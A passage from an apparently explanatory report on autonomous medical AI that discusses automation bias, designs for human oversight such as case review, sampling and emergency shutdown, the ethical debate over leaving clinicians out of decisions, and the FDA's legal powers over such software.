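Automation bias may also be weaker in some clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a live trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so they found no sign that the doctors were simply copying it. But in the lung-scan data, which also come from live care, rejections fell by more than half within two years, a change that a one-hour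 experiment cannot capture. The best evidence for a product would be a trial in the clinic that randomly assigns cases to the software alone or to the software with a reviewer, and checks the outcomes independently.

### What effective override needs

The experiments suggest that a reviewer needs several things to have a high *c* and a low *f*, starting with time. A clinician who spends two minutes on each of 200 renewals needs six hours and forty minutes. Effort also matters, even when nobody is in a hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labeled suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra work. A design that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written explanation to reject therefore lowers *c*.

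The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the software. The cardiologists caught AMIE's mistake about heart function because they could open the chart, and the physician in Xu's invented case could have checked the blood thinner's dose against the drug's label. A summary by the model that made the decision is much less useful. Another model can provide some independence. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, but only when a strong model was the final reviewer.

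Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from having clinicians commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, as is commonly suggested. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the AI in that trial was usually right, and the order probably matters more when it is wrong, which the trial did not test separately. The AI also has to analyze the case before seeing the clinician's answer, since seeing it first seemed to influence the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

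Hiding the software's uncertain answers is not a complete solution either. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding them increased false negatives.

The third condition is that reviewers are skilled. In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, so a hospital that assigns review to its lowest-paid staff cannot expect the same protection. Reviewers also need to decide some cases regularly without the software, partly to maintain their skills and partly so the hospital can check them.

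A reviewer must also have the authority to reject a decision and prevent it from taking effect. A nurse whose overrides need a manager's consent, or whose employer counts them against a productivity target, has less authority than the job title suggests. The European Union legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but appointing an overseer does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

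Finally, someone needs a way to stop the system, which is different from rejecting one of its decisions. Case-by-case approval, sampling and emergency shutdown protect patients against different failures, and a product can include one without the others.

Case-by-case approval, with a human in the loop, is the only one of these that can stop an individual error before it takes effect. It suits decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, where the reviewer has time and has information the software lacks. It is least useful when accurate software makes thousands of routine decisions, where the break-even value of *f* is tiny. Wu and colleagues go further, calling continuous case-by-case oversight "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable" as the volume of AI recommendations grows.

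Sampling means checking a selection of decisions, usually after they have taken effect, to measure *e*. Reviewers who check 5% of 10,000 renewals will see about 10 of the 200 errors, so even perfect reviewers would lower the error rate only from 2% to 1.9%. But if a software update raised *e* to 6%, careful reviewers would expect to find about 30 errors instead of 10 and would know that something had changed. They can also spend far longer on each case than someone who has to approve every decision. Random sampling is poor at finding rare but serious errors, however. An error that affects one renewal in 5,000 has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of 500, so high-risk drugs need heavier checking.

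Emergency shutdown immediately stops the software from making further decisions. It is the right response to a fault that affects many patients in the same way, such as an update that misreads kidney tests, because overriding decisions one at a time is not an adequate substitute. It requires a person on duty with permission to use it, a threshold agreed in advance, and a safe alternative for patients who were relying on the software. An insulin pump can return to a preset rate, but a prescription renewal service that shuts down on a Friday evening needs a clinician who can write the prescriptions before patients run out.

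## The ethical case for and against leaving the clinician out

A clinician's review can make the decisions of accurate software worse. But whether software should decide alone also depends on whether a patient should have a person to question and hold responsible, and people who accept the same error rates can still disagree about that.

### Where doctors' associations and their critics stand

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and several co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI working alone is likely to give better care than doctors working with or without AI. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), covers five cognitive tasks: getting medical information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI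 to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, notes that two of the co-authors are heavily involved in AI businesses. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company.

The American Medical Association (AMA) disagrees, though its policies leave more room for autonomous functions than its public statements suggest. In June 2026 the AMA said that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". At the same meeting, its delegates told it to seek laws on autonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing and other care. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) lists the conditions they want. Among other things, the treating physician must direct the tool's use, and auditable data must show that it is safe and effective. The AMA would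 not need such conditions if it opposed every autonomous tool. A doctor who sets the limits within which UpDoc adjusts insulin is arguably directing its use, as the first condition requires.

The June policies flatly reject autonomous systems for only one use, replacing physicians' review of insurance coverage. In October the AMA published a framework under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. This implies that AI could earn it. But on medical licenses, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, from November, answers "Not AI".

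The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) has the strictest wording. The association, an international federation of national medical associations, asks for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they affect a patient's care. But in the preamble it accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, "always under human accountability". A referral by IDx-DR to an eye specialist may change a patient's care before any physician has reviewed the result, which breaks the review rule but is consistent with the preamble. The association does not explain how to reconcile the two, but it probably regards review as the normal arrangement and human accountability as a requirement without exceptions.

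### Access, cost and consistency

Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, bases his case for automated renewals on patients who cannot get an appointment. He reasons that people come to harm when they run out of a routine medicine, that waiting for a clinician causes many of these gaps, and that software can renew such prescriptions safely. If so, requiring a clinician harms some of the patients the rule is supposed to protect. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) cites a federal estimate that patients not taking their medicines as prescribed costs the health system more than $100 billion a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of that to trouble with renewals, which he says disproportionately affects poor, rural and older people. That would put the cost of renewal problems at about $30 billion a year, but it does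 not show how much software would save.

The best reply is that the appointment itself has value. As *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out, physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. A man whose blood pressure tablets arrive without a visit may not find out that he also has diabetes. This is a serious loss for patients who would have kept the appointment, but not for those who would have stopped taking the tablets instead. Doctronic limits how many renewals in a row a patient can get without seeing a doctor, which partly answers the objection.

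Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, makes a related argument about cost. He told the Associated Press that routine tasks consume much of doctors' scarce time, and that if software took them over, each doctor could manage thousands more patients (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician who does not think renewals are especially risky, asks who would benefit. He told Managed Healthcare Executive that if a renewal company also sells to insurers, its real target may be drug spending, not patients' well-being.

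Oskowitz's plan also depends on doctors having time for the cases that software hands over. Suppose a doctor's list grows from 2,000 patients to 6,000, and each month 5% of them have a problem the software cannot resolve. The doctor then has 300 difficult cases a month instead of 100. Automating the easy work frees time for some of them, but a company that makes the list too long weakens the safeguard of having a doctor handle these cases.

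Consistency is another reason to automate. Patients with the same condition should get the same treatment, but doctors vary, as the radiologists reading lung scans did, while software with fixed rules gives the same answer every time. Emanuel and his co-authors come close to this argument when they list following guidelines among the things AI does well. The argument favors products like UpDoc over chatbots, whose answers can vary, and consistency only helps if the rule suits the patient.

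### When requiring a clinician could be wrong

Emanuel and colleagues also argue that adding a clinician can harm patients even when one is available. Spelled out, with a moral premise that they leave implicit, the reasoning is:

1. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together.
2. AI is close to that point on the five tasks.
3. Patients should get whichever kind of care has the best results.
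4. Therefore, once AI reaches that point, it will be wrong to require a clinician to approve each decision.

Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors. A doctor who catches half of such a system's mistakes must wrongly change fewer than about one in 2,000 of its correct decisions to avoid leaving patients worse off, and few people could stay that accurate all day.

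The first premise fits the average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but it need not hold in every case. A reviewer who can open the chart and find a missing date may improve even a very good system's decisions.

The second premise is the weaker one. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the underlying studies did not test real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing with real patients, and blames the shortage of such studies on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji notes that over decades of attempts to improve care, hospitals adopted many measures of good practice that turned out to have little connection with patients' health. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, where better records did not measurably reduce treatment failure.

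*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, compares these studies to licensing exams, which isolate a doctor's reasoning but do not cover the whole job. The comparison seems about right, because exam results are useful evidence about a candidate but are not enough on their own to let the candidate practice.

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to human approval of individual decisions. The criticism also extends to humans on the loop, but a supervisor who samples decisions afterward and can shut the system down has few chances to make a correct decision wrong.

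### Choosing the right comparison

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the software with different things. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He is comparing the software with care in a hospital full of doctors, while Pavelle is comparing it with waiting days for a refill. Emanuel compares it with the typical doctor, and concedes that nobody knows exactly how often typical doctors misdiagnose patients.

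For an individual patient, the fair comparison is with whatever would otherwise happen to that patient. Suppose 1,000 people need a renewal, clinicians get 1% of renewals wrong and software gets 2% wrong. The answer depends on how many people would go without if they had to wait for a clinician:

| | 200 would go without | 10 would go without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals if a clinician must decide | 8 | 10 |
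| Wrong renewals if software decides | 20 | 20 |
| Extra wrong renewals from software | 12 | 10 |
| Gaps in treatment that software prevents | 200 | 10 |

In the first town, the less accurate software is the better choice unless a wrong renewal does about 17 times as much harm as a gap in treatment. In the second, it is better only if a wrong renewal does no more harm than a gap. The same product could therefore suit a county without a doctor but not a suburb with plenty of them.

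The comparison with no care can also be misused. Doctor shortages are partly a result of policy, and Iowa responded to its own by funding hundreds of new training posts. If a state approves weak software because rural patients have nothing better, it has less reason to find them something better. Downing worries that automated renewal could become the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, while wealthier patients keep their long visits. The physician Robert Wachter has predicted that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors reject that description because they expect AI-only care to be better. If they are right, poorer patients might get more accurate decisions and richer patients more of a doctor's time, which would still be unequal, but not in the way Wachter expects.

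### Objections that better performance could answer

Some of the case against autonomy is about errors, so better software or better testing could in principle answer it.

*Missing context* is the most familiar example. A good decision depends on facts that are not in the record, and software often has only the record, so it will sometimes decide wrongly where a doctor in the room would not. Narang (2026) cautions that tests of AI on written cases leave out the visual and auditory cues of real practice. A doctor may notice that a patient is gray and breathless before reading the notes. But cameras, microphones and better questions could supply some of these cues, and doctors who now sign renewals without seeing the patient lack them too.

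Automating decisions at scale creates a risk of *correlated error*. Every copy of a program has the same faults, whereas different doctors make different mistakes, so a program with a low average error rate can still harm many people at once. Suppose a program handles a million prescription renewals a month, 5% of them for patients with weak kidneys. If an update made it misread kidney tests, it could mishandle 50,000 renewals within a month. If a thousand doctors shared that workload and one of them misread the tests in the same way, that doctor would mishandle about 50.

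Supporters of automation can reply that a shared fault is also easier to find and to correct everywhere. If the company notices the fault after one day, it will have affected about 1,700 renewals, whereas the doctor's misunderstanding may last for years. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for gradual releases, close monitoring and a backup than for a doctor's signature on each case. Doctors who all accept the same program's advice would repeat its mistakes too. The World Medical Association wants hospitals to keep clinicians able to do essential tasks when AI is unavailable or unreliable. Emanuel agrees that hospitals will need skilled doctors during a power cut or a cyberattack.

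The objection from fairness is *uneven error*. Software tends to be less accurate for groups on which developers have less data, and an average can hide this. If a program gets 1% of decisions wrong for nine-tenths of patients and 6% wrong for the rest, its overall error rate is 1.5%. It would look better than doctors who get 2% wrong for everybody, though it triples the error rate for one patient in ten. The World Medical Association therefore asks for an assessment of a system's effects on vulnerable and underrepresented groups before anyone uses it, and for special attention to those groups' results afterward.

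Doctors also treat some groups worse than others, and their unequal treatment is harder to measure than software's because it is spread over thousands of people's judgments. A regulator can test software on each group separately and demand a fix. Until the fix arrives, the regulator must choose between exposing the worse-served group to more errors and excluding that group from a service that everyone else can use. Excluding the group is safer only if its members can see a clinician instead.

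### Objections that accuracy alone cannot answer

Other objections would remain even if the software made fewer mistakes than any doctor.

Proponents of the accountability objection argue that an injured patient should be able to demand an explanation from someone and see that person face consequences. Because software cannot explain itself in that sense or suffer a penalty, they conclude that a person must make the decision. The World Medical Association insists that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment always lies with the physician.

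But a person can answer for a decision without having made it, as the head of a laboratory does for its automated blood tests. In an earlier policy, the AMA itself said that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and must accept it, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*. The objection is much stronger against a company that accepts no responsibility, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system. Even a company that pays compensation may never explain to the patient what went wrong. Naming a doctor as responsible for hundreds of decisions they had no time to read is no better, because the doctor can accept blame for the decisions but can't explain them.

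A second objection is that a person should decide because patients are entitled to question decisions about their own bodies, and a program may offer them no one to question. The World Medical Association wants patients to have understandable explanations, a right to dispute AI recommendations they think are wrong, and redress. Patients can have all of this when software makes the first decision, provided that someone with the authority to change that decision reviews it on request. Many patients would also find it easier to challenge a program than a surgeon.

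Even with an appeals process, the right to contest a decision helps only patients who have reason to think the decision was wrong. A patient who is refused a renewal has that reason, but one whose chest X-ray ChestLink wrongly reports as normal has none until the disease causes symptoms. For decisions that clear people, most of the protection therefore has to come from testing and sampling.

The hardest objection to answer concerns patients' values. The right treatment depends partly on what a patient cares about. Doctors learn this by talking with the patient, but a program that optimizes a medical result may never collect this information. The AMA's August 2026 framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, makes physicians responsible for reaching decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Philip Bernard, who chairs a committee on AI at the Texas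 Medical Association, predicts in the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that replacing physicians' decisions with autonomous agents will break down the relationship between patients and physicians.

Patients can also tell a program their preferences, without the time limit of a ten-minute doctor's visit. This works well for those who already know what they want, but many people facing a serious choice work that out by talking to somebody. Whether they could do so equally well with software is partly an empirical question, but some would object to using software this way even if it worked.

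### Whether patients have a claim to a human decision

The World Medical Association holds that patients should keep the right, "where feasible", to refuse AI and ask for an assessment by humans only. The right to refuse is stronger than the right to a human assessment, because competent adults may already refuse treatment that would help them, and the software's accuracy does not change that. A human assessment takes up a clinician's time, which other patients also need. A right to one is therefore hard to justify for a tablet renewal in a town with one doctor, but much easier to justify for a decision about whether to amputate a leg.

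Neither claim supports a rule that a human must decide for everyone. The preferences of patients who want an immediate answer from software also count, and making them wait for a signature does nothing for those who want a doctor. For many routine decisions, the better policy is to offer both and keep the wait for a clinician short, because patients have little real choice if software is available today and a doctor only in six weeks.

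Some weak evidence suggests that patients accept automation for simple tasks. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that early interest was very strong among people who had run out of medicine and waited days for a refill. He is selling the service, and these are the patients with the most to gain from it. What patients believe they are accepting also matters. Doctronic's homepage called the software "your private and personal AI doctor", and Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that no such thing exists.

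People may also stop accepting automated decisions after a well-publicized death. Emanuel told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". If a regulator followed that feeling and held software to a far stricter standard than doctors, more patients could die overall. Still, people may reasonably fear a fault that could affect thousands of others, or a death that nobody is held responsible for.

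### A sore throat, a stroke and the end of life

These considerations matter more in some decisions than in others. Pavelle names strep throat as a condition AI might soon prescribe for. A swab can detect the bacteria, the usual antibiotics are familiar, and patients mostly want the same thing, to get better quickly. The main dangers are overlooking an allergy, mistaking a more serious infection for a sore throat, and prescribing antibiotics unnecessarily, which promotes resistance. Testing can show how often software makes each mistake, and a patient who gets worse can usually still see a doctor in time. If the software does well and refers anyone who has trouble breathing or swallowing to a doctor, there is little ethical reason to make other patients wait for a clinician's signature.

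Whether to leave the clinician out is a harder question for a stroke caused by a clot than for a sore throat. A clot-dissolving drug can prevent lasting disability if the patient gets it within the first few hours, but it can also cause fatal bleeding in the brain. Both delay and error can do permanent harm, and a right to contest the decision a week later would come too late to prevent it. Accuracy and speed therefore matter more here, and there would be a strong case for letting software decide if it reliably chose better and faster than the available doctors.

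Software that decides on its own whether to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug would have to be shown to work in real emergencies, where the time of the first symptom may come from a confused relative. Hospital staff are already at the bedside, so a doctor's check may add only a minute or two. For now it makes sense to let software summon the stroke team on its own, since a false alarm does little harm, and to leave the decision about the drug to a doctor. The case for letting software decide is stronger in a small hospital with no stroke specialist.

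When a dying patient's family must decide whether to continue mechanical ventilation, the right choice may depend on what the patient values. One person would accept months in intensive care for a small chance of going home, and another would refuse. Better predictions of survival help both of them, but they do not determine the choice. There is usually time to talk, and such decisions are rare enough that it is reasonable to spend a doctor's time on them.

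Suppose a patient is unconscious and software could predict her wishes more accurately than her daughter can. Its prediction would be useful evidence, and the daughter should probably hear it. But many people would want their daughter to decide because of their relationship with her, not because she would guess best, and more accurate software would not change that reason.

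## What the FDA can require, and where its authority stops

Whatever the merits of leaving the clinician out, the FDA can act only through the powers Congress has given it. Most of these are in title 21 of the U.S. Code, between sections 360c and 360l, and most require the agency to establish something first, such as a particular kind of risk. (The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act numbers the same provisions differently, so section 360j of the Code is section 520 of the Act.)

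Suppose a company wants to sell software that adjusts patients' blood pressure tablets at home, without a clinician approving each change. The FDA's powers would apply to the company in roughly the following order.

### Before the software goes on sale

The company chooses its device's intended use. In a 510(k) review, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* (section 360c) requires the FDA to determine that use from the labeling the company proposes. If the labeling says the software treats only adults with uncomplicated high blood pressure, the FDA reviews it for that use. If the agency's device director finds that people are reasonably likely to use the product for something else and that this could cause harm, the FDA can require a warning, for example that nobody has tested the software in people with kidney failure. Once the labeling carries the warning, the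 FDA must clear a device that is otherwise substantially equivalent, even if it still expects misuse.

The FDA can also restrict the sale, distribution or use of a device. Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* (section 360j), it can issue a regulation that requires a licensed practitioner's authorization or sets other conditions. It must first determine that, without the restriction, it could not be reasonably sure the device is safe and effective. It can limit use to people with particular training only if safe and effective use requires that, and it can't exclude doctors solely because they lack a specialty board's certificate.

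Many devices are prescription-only under the FDA's ordinary labeling rules, without a special regulation of this kind. Either way, a doctor usually authorizes the device once, at the start of treatment, and the software then makes many decisions, as with UpDoc. Prescription-only status doesn't keep a clinician in the loop for those decisions.

The FDA can demand clinical evidence, but only within limits. For premarket approval, a company normally has to show effectiveness through well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones where appropriate, though the FDA can accept other valid scientific evidence. For a 510(k), the agency can ask for clinical data if the new device's technology differs from the old one's. In both cases it must consider the "least burdensome" way to answer the question, and it may ask only for the minimum information that would support its decision. The FDA could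 probably insist on a trial of the blood pressure software, because computer testing can't show how patients respond to its dose changes. The agency would have a harder time requiring a five-year trial that counts strokes if twelve weeks of data on blood pressure and side effects would be enough.

The company needs permission to run that trial if the device poses a significant risk. Its application counts as approved after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the agency may not object on the ground that the study is too weak to support later authorization. A company can therefore lawfully run a weak trial and learn only afterward that the FDA won't accept it.

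Special controls are the FDA's most useful tool for autonomous functions in Class II. The statute lists performance standards, patient registries, postmarket surveillance, guidelines and "other appropriate actions as the Secretary deems necessary". The Secretary of Health and Human Services formally holds these powers, and the FDA exercises them. *Performance standards* (section 360d of the U.S. Code) requires the FDA to set a performance standard for a Class II device if it determines one is necessary.

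A company that seeks De Novo classification in Class II must write the first draft of the special controls. The FDA can decline the request if the risk is more than moderate, or if general controls are not enough and nobody can devise special controls that would reduce the risk. The device then stays in Class III, where the U.S. Code's *Premarket approval* (section 360e) requires a full approval application, the hardest route. A device that changes doses without supervision would face this requirement if neither the company nor the FDA could say what would make those changes safe.

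In *human factors testing*, researchers watch the intended users operate a product under realistic conditions and record their mistakes. For the blood pressure software, they might check whether patients understand a message to seek emergency care. The FDA can require such tests through a special control or through its manufacturing rules, which section 360j allows to cover design validation before production. The FDA's guidance on how to run the tests is only a recommendation.

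#### Planned changes

A company that significantly changes a device after authorization generally needs a new submission. Since 2022, it has not needed one for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, such as UpDoc's. Under section 360e-4 of the U.S. Code, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't launch a faulty version by promising to fix it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device its clearance was based on. The FDA may require new labeling as the device changes and a notice if it stops working as intended, and may set performance requirements for each change.

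Another clause of the same section requires a company claiming equivalence to a competitor's product to compare its own product with the version the FDA originally reviewed. This prevents limits from loosening with each new product. Suppose the FDA reviewed one company's software with a limit of 20% per dose change, and the company's plan allows it to go to 30%. Without the clause, a competitor could claim equivalence to the 30% version and obtain its own plan to reach 40%, and its product could then become the basis for the next claim.

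A company probably cannot use a predetermined change control plan to remove the clinician. If the FDA cleared software to draft orders for a doctor's signature and the company now wants it to send them, the software would take over the doctor's decision. The FDA could reasonably call that a new intended use, and the software would then no longer be substantially equivalent to the earlier device it was compared with for clearance. The company must follow its plan, but the FDA's August 2025 guidance on what a plan should contain is nonbinding, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Congress has also imposed binding cybersecurity duties on makers of devices that can connect to the internet, which would include almost any software of this kind.

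### After the software goes on sale

The maker must report to the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The weakness of this rule for autonomous functions is that the maker may never learn of the problem. A doctor who signs each order may notice a strange dose and complain to the company. If software sends the orders alone and a patient faints at home, perhaps nobody connects the fainting to the order, and the company has nothing to report.

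The FDA can fill some of this gap by ordering a study. The U.S. Code's *Postmarket surveillance* (section 360l) covers Class II and III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, probably including software that changes doses. Under that section, the FDA can make surveillance a condition of clearance only for devices with significant expected use in children. For an adult product, it would have to issue a separate order or include surveillance in the special controls.

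If software poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* (section 360h) lets the FDA order the company to warn doctors and patients. After an informal hearing, the FDA can order a repair, replacement or refund if it also has reason to believe that the maker designed or manufactured the device badly by the standards of the time. When it finds a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, it must order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA may also order a recall.

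Congress wrote these remedies for physical products. The order to stop using a device goes to professionals and facilities, and a recall cannot take a device away from an individual. That works for an eye camera in a clinic, but a patient with an app on her phone is entitled only to notice of the risk. If the app depends on the company's servers, the company can switch it off within minutes, but section 360h does not expressly mention remote shutdown. The FDA should require an off switch as a special control before authorization, so that it doesn't have to argue in an emergency about whether running a server counts as distribution.

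### Five limits for one product

These powers can produce quite specific limits. For the blood pressure software, the FDA and the company might settle on the following.

| Limit | Possible rule | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | Lisinopril and amlodipine only | The authorized intended use |
| Excluded patients | Anyone who is pregnant or has severe kidney disease | A special control requiring the software to check, and a warning in the labeling |
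| Maximum dose change | One step every four weeks, up to a ceiling the doctor sets | A special control requiring dose limits, with the figures in the company's submission |
| Mandatory escalation | A clinician calls the same day if pressure exceeds 180/120; the app directs patients with chest pain to emergency services | A special control, supported by human factors tests |
| Stop condition | No increase without a kidney test in the past year; the company suspends the service if an audit finds more than 1% of doses wrong | Special controls on the design and on surveillance |

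The company would have to obey all five. FDA guidance might also recommend how many doses to audit or how many patients to include in the usability tests, but the company could propose something else.

The regulation may contain few numerical requirements. The special controls for IDx-DR set no minimum accuracy, and a regulation for blood pressure software could require dose limits without specifying them. The next company could then use limits suited to a different drug, but it could also negotiate looser ones, and the public might never see them.

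A limit in the labeling is also weaker than one built into the software. A warning about pregnancy works only if someone reads it and acts on it, and the FDA has much less power over a doctor who ignores the warning than over the company that prints it. The software can enforce the same limit by including a pregnancy question and stopping if the answer is yes.

### Doctors' freedom to depart from the label

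The practice-of-medicine clause, section 396 of the U.S. Code, protects *off-label use*, in which a practitioner uses a legally marketed device for a purpose or patient that the authorized labeling does not cover. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food* (2022) quotes a court's view that regulating a physician's off-label use of a device is "not the province of the FDA."

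If the FDA authorized the software only for high blood pressure, a doctor could probably still set it up for a patient with heart failure, for whom lisinopril is also a standard drug. The company could not promote the software for that use, and the doctor would still answer to the state medical board and the courts.

But the clause protects a "health care practitioner", and software is not licensed as one. If a program chose by itself to treat heart failure, it would be doing something its maker had no authorization for, and the maker could not defend it by citing the freedom the clause gives doctors. The clause therefore restricts the FDA less when software decides than when a doctor does. A company might answer that a doctor prescribed the program, so its choices are the doctor's. That argument is fair for a product like UpDoc, which follows a plan the doctor wrote, but weak for a service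 that patients sign up for themselves.

### The electric shock case

Because of the clause, the FDA once lost a case about banning a single use of a device. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential facility in Massachusetts for people with disabilities, used a device that gives electric shocks to the skin to stop residents from injuring themselves or attacking others. In 2020 the FDA banned such devices for that purpose but left similar devices lawful for other purposes, such as helping people quit smoking.

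The center and some residents' families challenged the ban. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute, the FDA argued that section 396 did not constrain it. In July 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the FDA could ban a device completely. But it reasoned that a device still on sale for other uses was legally marketed, so forbidding doctors to use it for one condition interfered with the practice of medicine. The dissenting judge thought the power to ban a device outright included the power to ban one use of it.

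After the ruling, the FDA could stop one harmful use only by banning the useful ones too. Otherwise, it had to leave the matter to the states.

Congress changed the law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Banned devices* (section 360f) now lets the FDA ban "one or more intended uses" of a device, and a device banned for a use is no longer "legally marketed" under section 396 when intended for that use. This removed the step that the court's reasoning depended on. In 2024 the FDA again proposed banning the shock devices, under the new wording.

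The FDA could ban a program from prescribing opioids unsupervised but still allow it to adjust blood pressure tablets. Before imposing the ban, the agency would have to find, on all available data, substantial deception or an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". If new labeling could solve the problem, it would first have to give the company time to make the change. It would then have to issue a regulation, which opponents could challenge in a federal appeals court within 30 days, and the court could not uphold a ban that lacked substantial evidence. The FDA can put a proposed ban into effect immediately if the danger is direct and substantial enough, but an order to stop distribution is better for dealing with a sudden fault.

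### Software the FDA cannot reach

None of these powers applies to software outside the definition of a device, including the decision support that Congress exempted. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA to respect that boundary in its plans for generative AI. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in JAMA, notes that federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects patients' care.

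The FDA can regulate most autonomous functions, but administrative software outside its authority can still harm patients. A program that allocates a hospital's appointments may count as administrative support even if its mistakes delay someone's cancer treatment.

### Whether the FDA could require a clinician in every loop

The FDA could probably require a human in the loop for a single type of device. It might authorize the blood pressure software only to draft dose changes, or write a special control under which no change takes effect until a clinician confirms it. The practice-of-medicine clause is a weak objection to either, because both govern how a company builds and sells its product, and section 396 expressly preserves several restrictions of that kind.

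A rule requiring clinicians to confirm the results of all medical AI would be much harder to defend. Under section 360c, the FDA must consider what would make a particular type of device reasonably safe and effective, and it has already decided that a clinician need not confirm IDx-DR's result. To move an existing type into a stricter class, the FDA needs new information, a published proposal, a meeting of an expert panel and a public comment period. It could not avoid these steps by putting the rule in guidance, because companies may depart from guidance.

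The evidence on human review would also make a universal requirement for it harder to defend. A company with accurate software could argue that review makes its product less safe, and the FDA would need evidence that review helps with that kind of decision. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to an agency's reading, so the FDA could not count on winning a close dispute over its powers.

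Even a lawful requirement might not produce careful review. The FDA could make the company disable the approval button until the clinician opens the patient's record, but it has no general power to limit how many records a hospital gives that clinician in an hour. Some of the oversight therefore falls to hospitals. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bressman asked what it would mean for hospitals to credential AI tools locally, as they do their doctors. Another speaker in the interview called it "nonnegotiable" for hospitals to test tools on their own patients, citing a widely sold sepsis model whose reported performance did not carry over elsewhere.

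### Whether it could authorize software to do a doctor's work

In August 2026, as federal officials considered how to regulate generative AI devices, some legal experts questioned the FDA's authority over devices capable of a doctor's duties and worried about confusion between regulators, Law360 reports. Such confusion could arise if the FDA began to assess whether software is competent to treat patients, because state medical boards make much the same judgment about doctors, and the two could reach different conclusions.

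The FDA's authority over the product seems fairly secure. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, not on whether a doctor used to do the work, as IDx-DR shows. The FDA's authority is more doubtful for a program that claims to practice medicine generally. Under section 360c, the FDA judges safety and effectiveness for the patients the device is meant for and the conditions of use in its labeling. A company can test a program meant for adults with uncomplicated high blood pressure, but it can't test one meant for any patient with any condition.

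FDA authorization would also not make software a prescriber. Under the U.S. Code, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that the prescriber authorized. Any other dispensing makes the drug misbranded, which violates federal law. The blood pressure software can comply if a doctor's prescription covers the whole range of doses it may choose. Software that writes new prescriptions without a doctor needs a law that treats it as a licensed practitioner. The proposed Healthy Technology Act would do this at the federal level for AI that both the FDA and the state concerned have authorized.

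### Whether AI belongs in device law at all

Some critics think these difficulties show that Congress should stop treating medical AI as a device. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, traces the problem to the late 1980s, when the FDA decided to apply a law about physical objects to standalone software. Kim compares this to classifying methods for peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. In 1986, the consumer law scholar Vincent Brannigan told Congress that FDA staff treated software as "some kind of new bedpan". In Kim's view, the FDA repeated the mistake with AI, whose core is learned statistical relationships rather than instructions that someone wrote.

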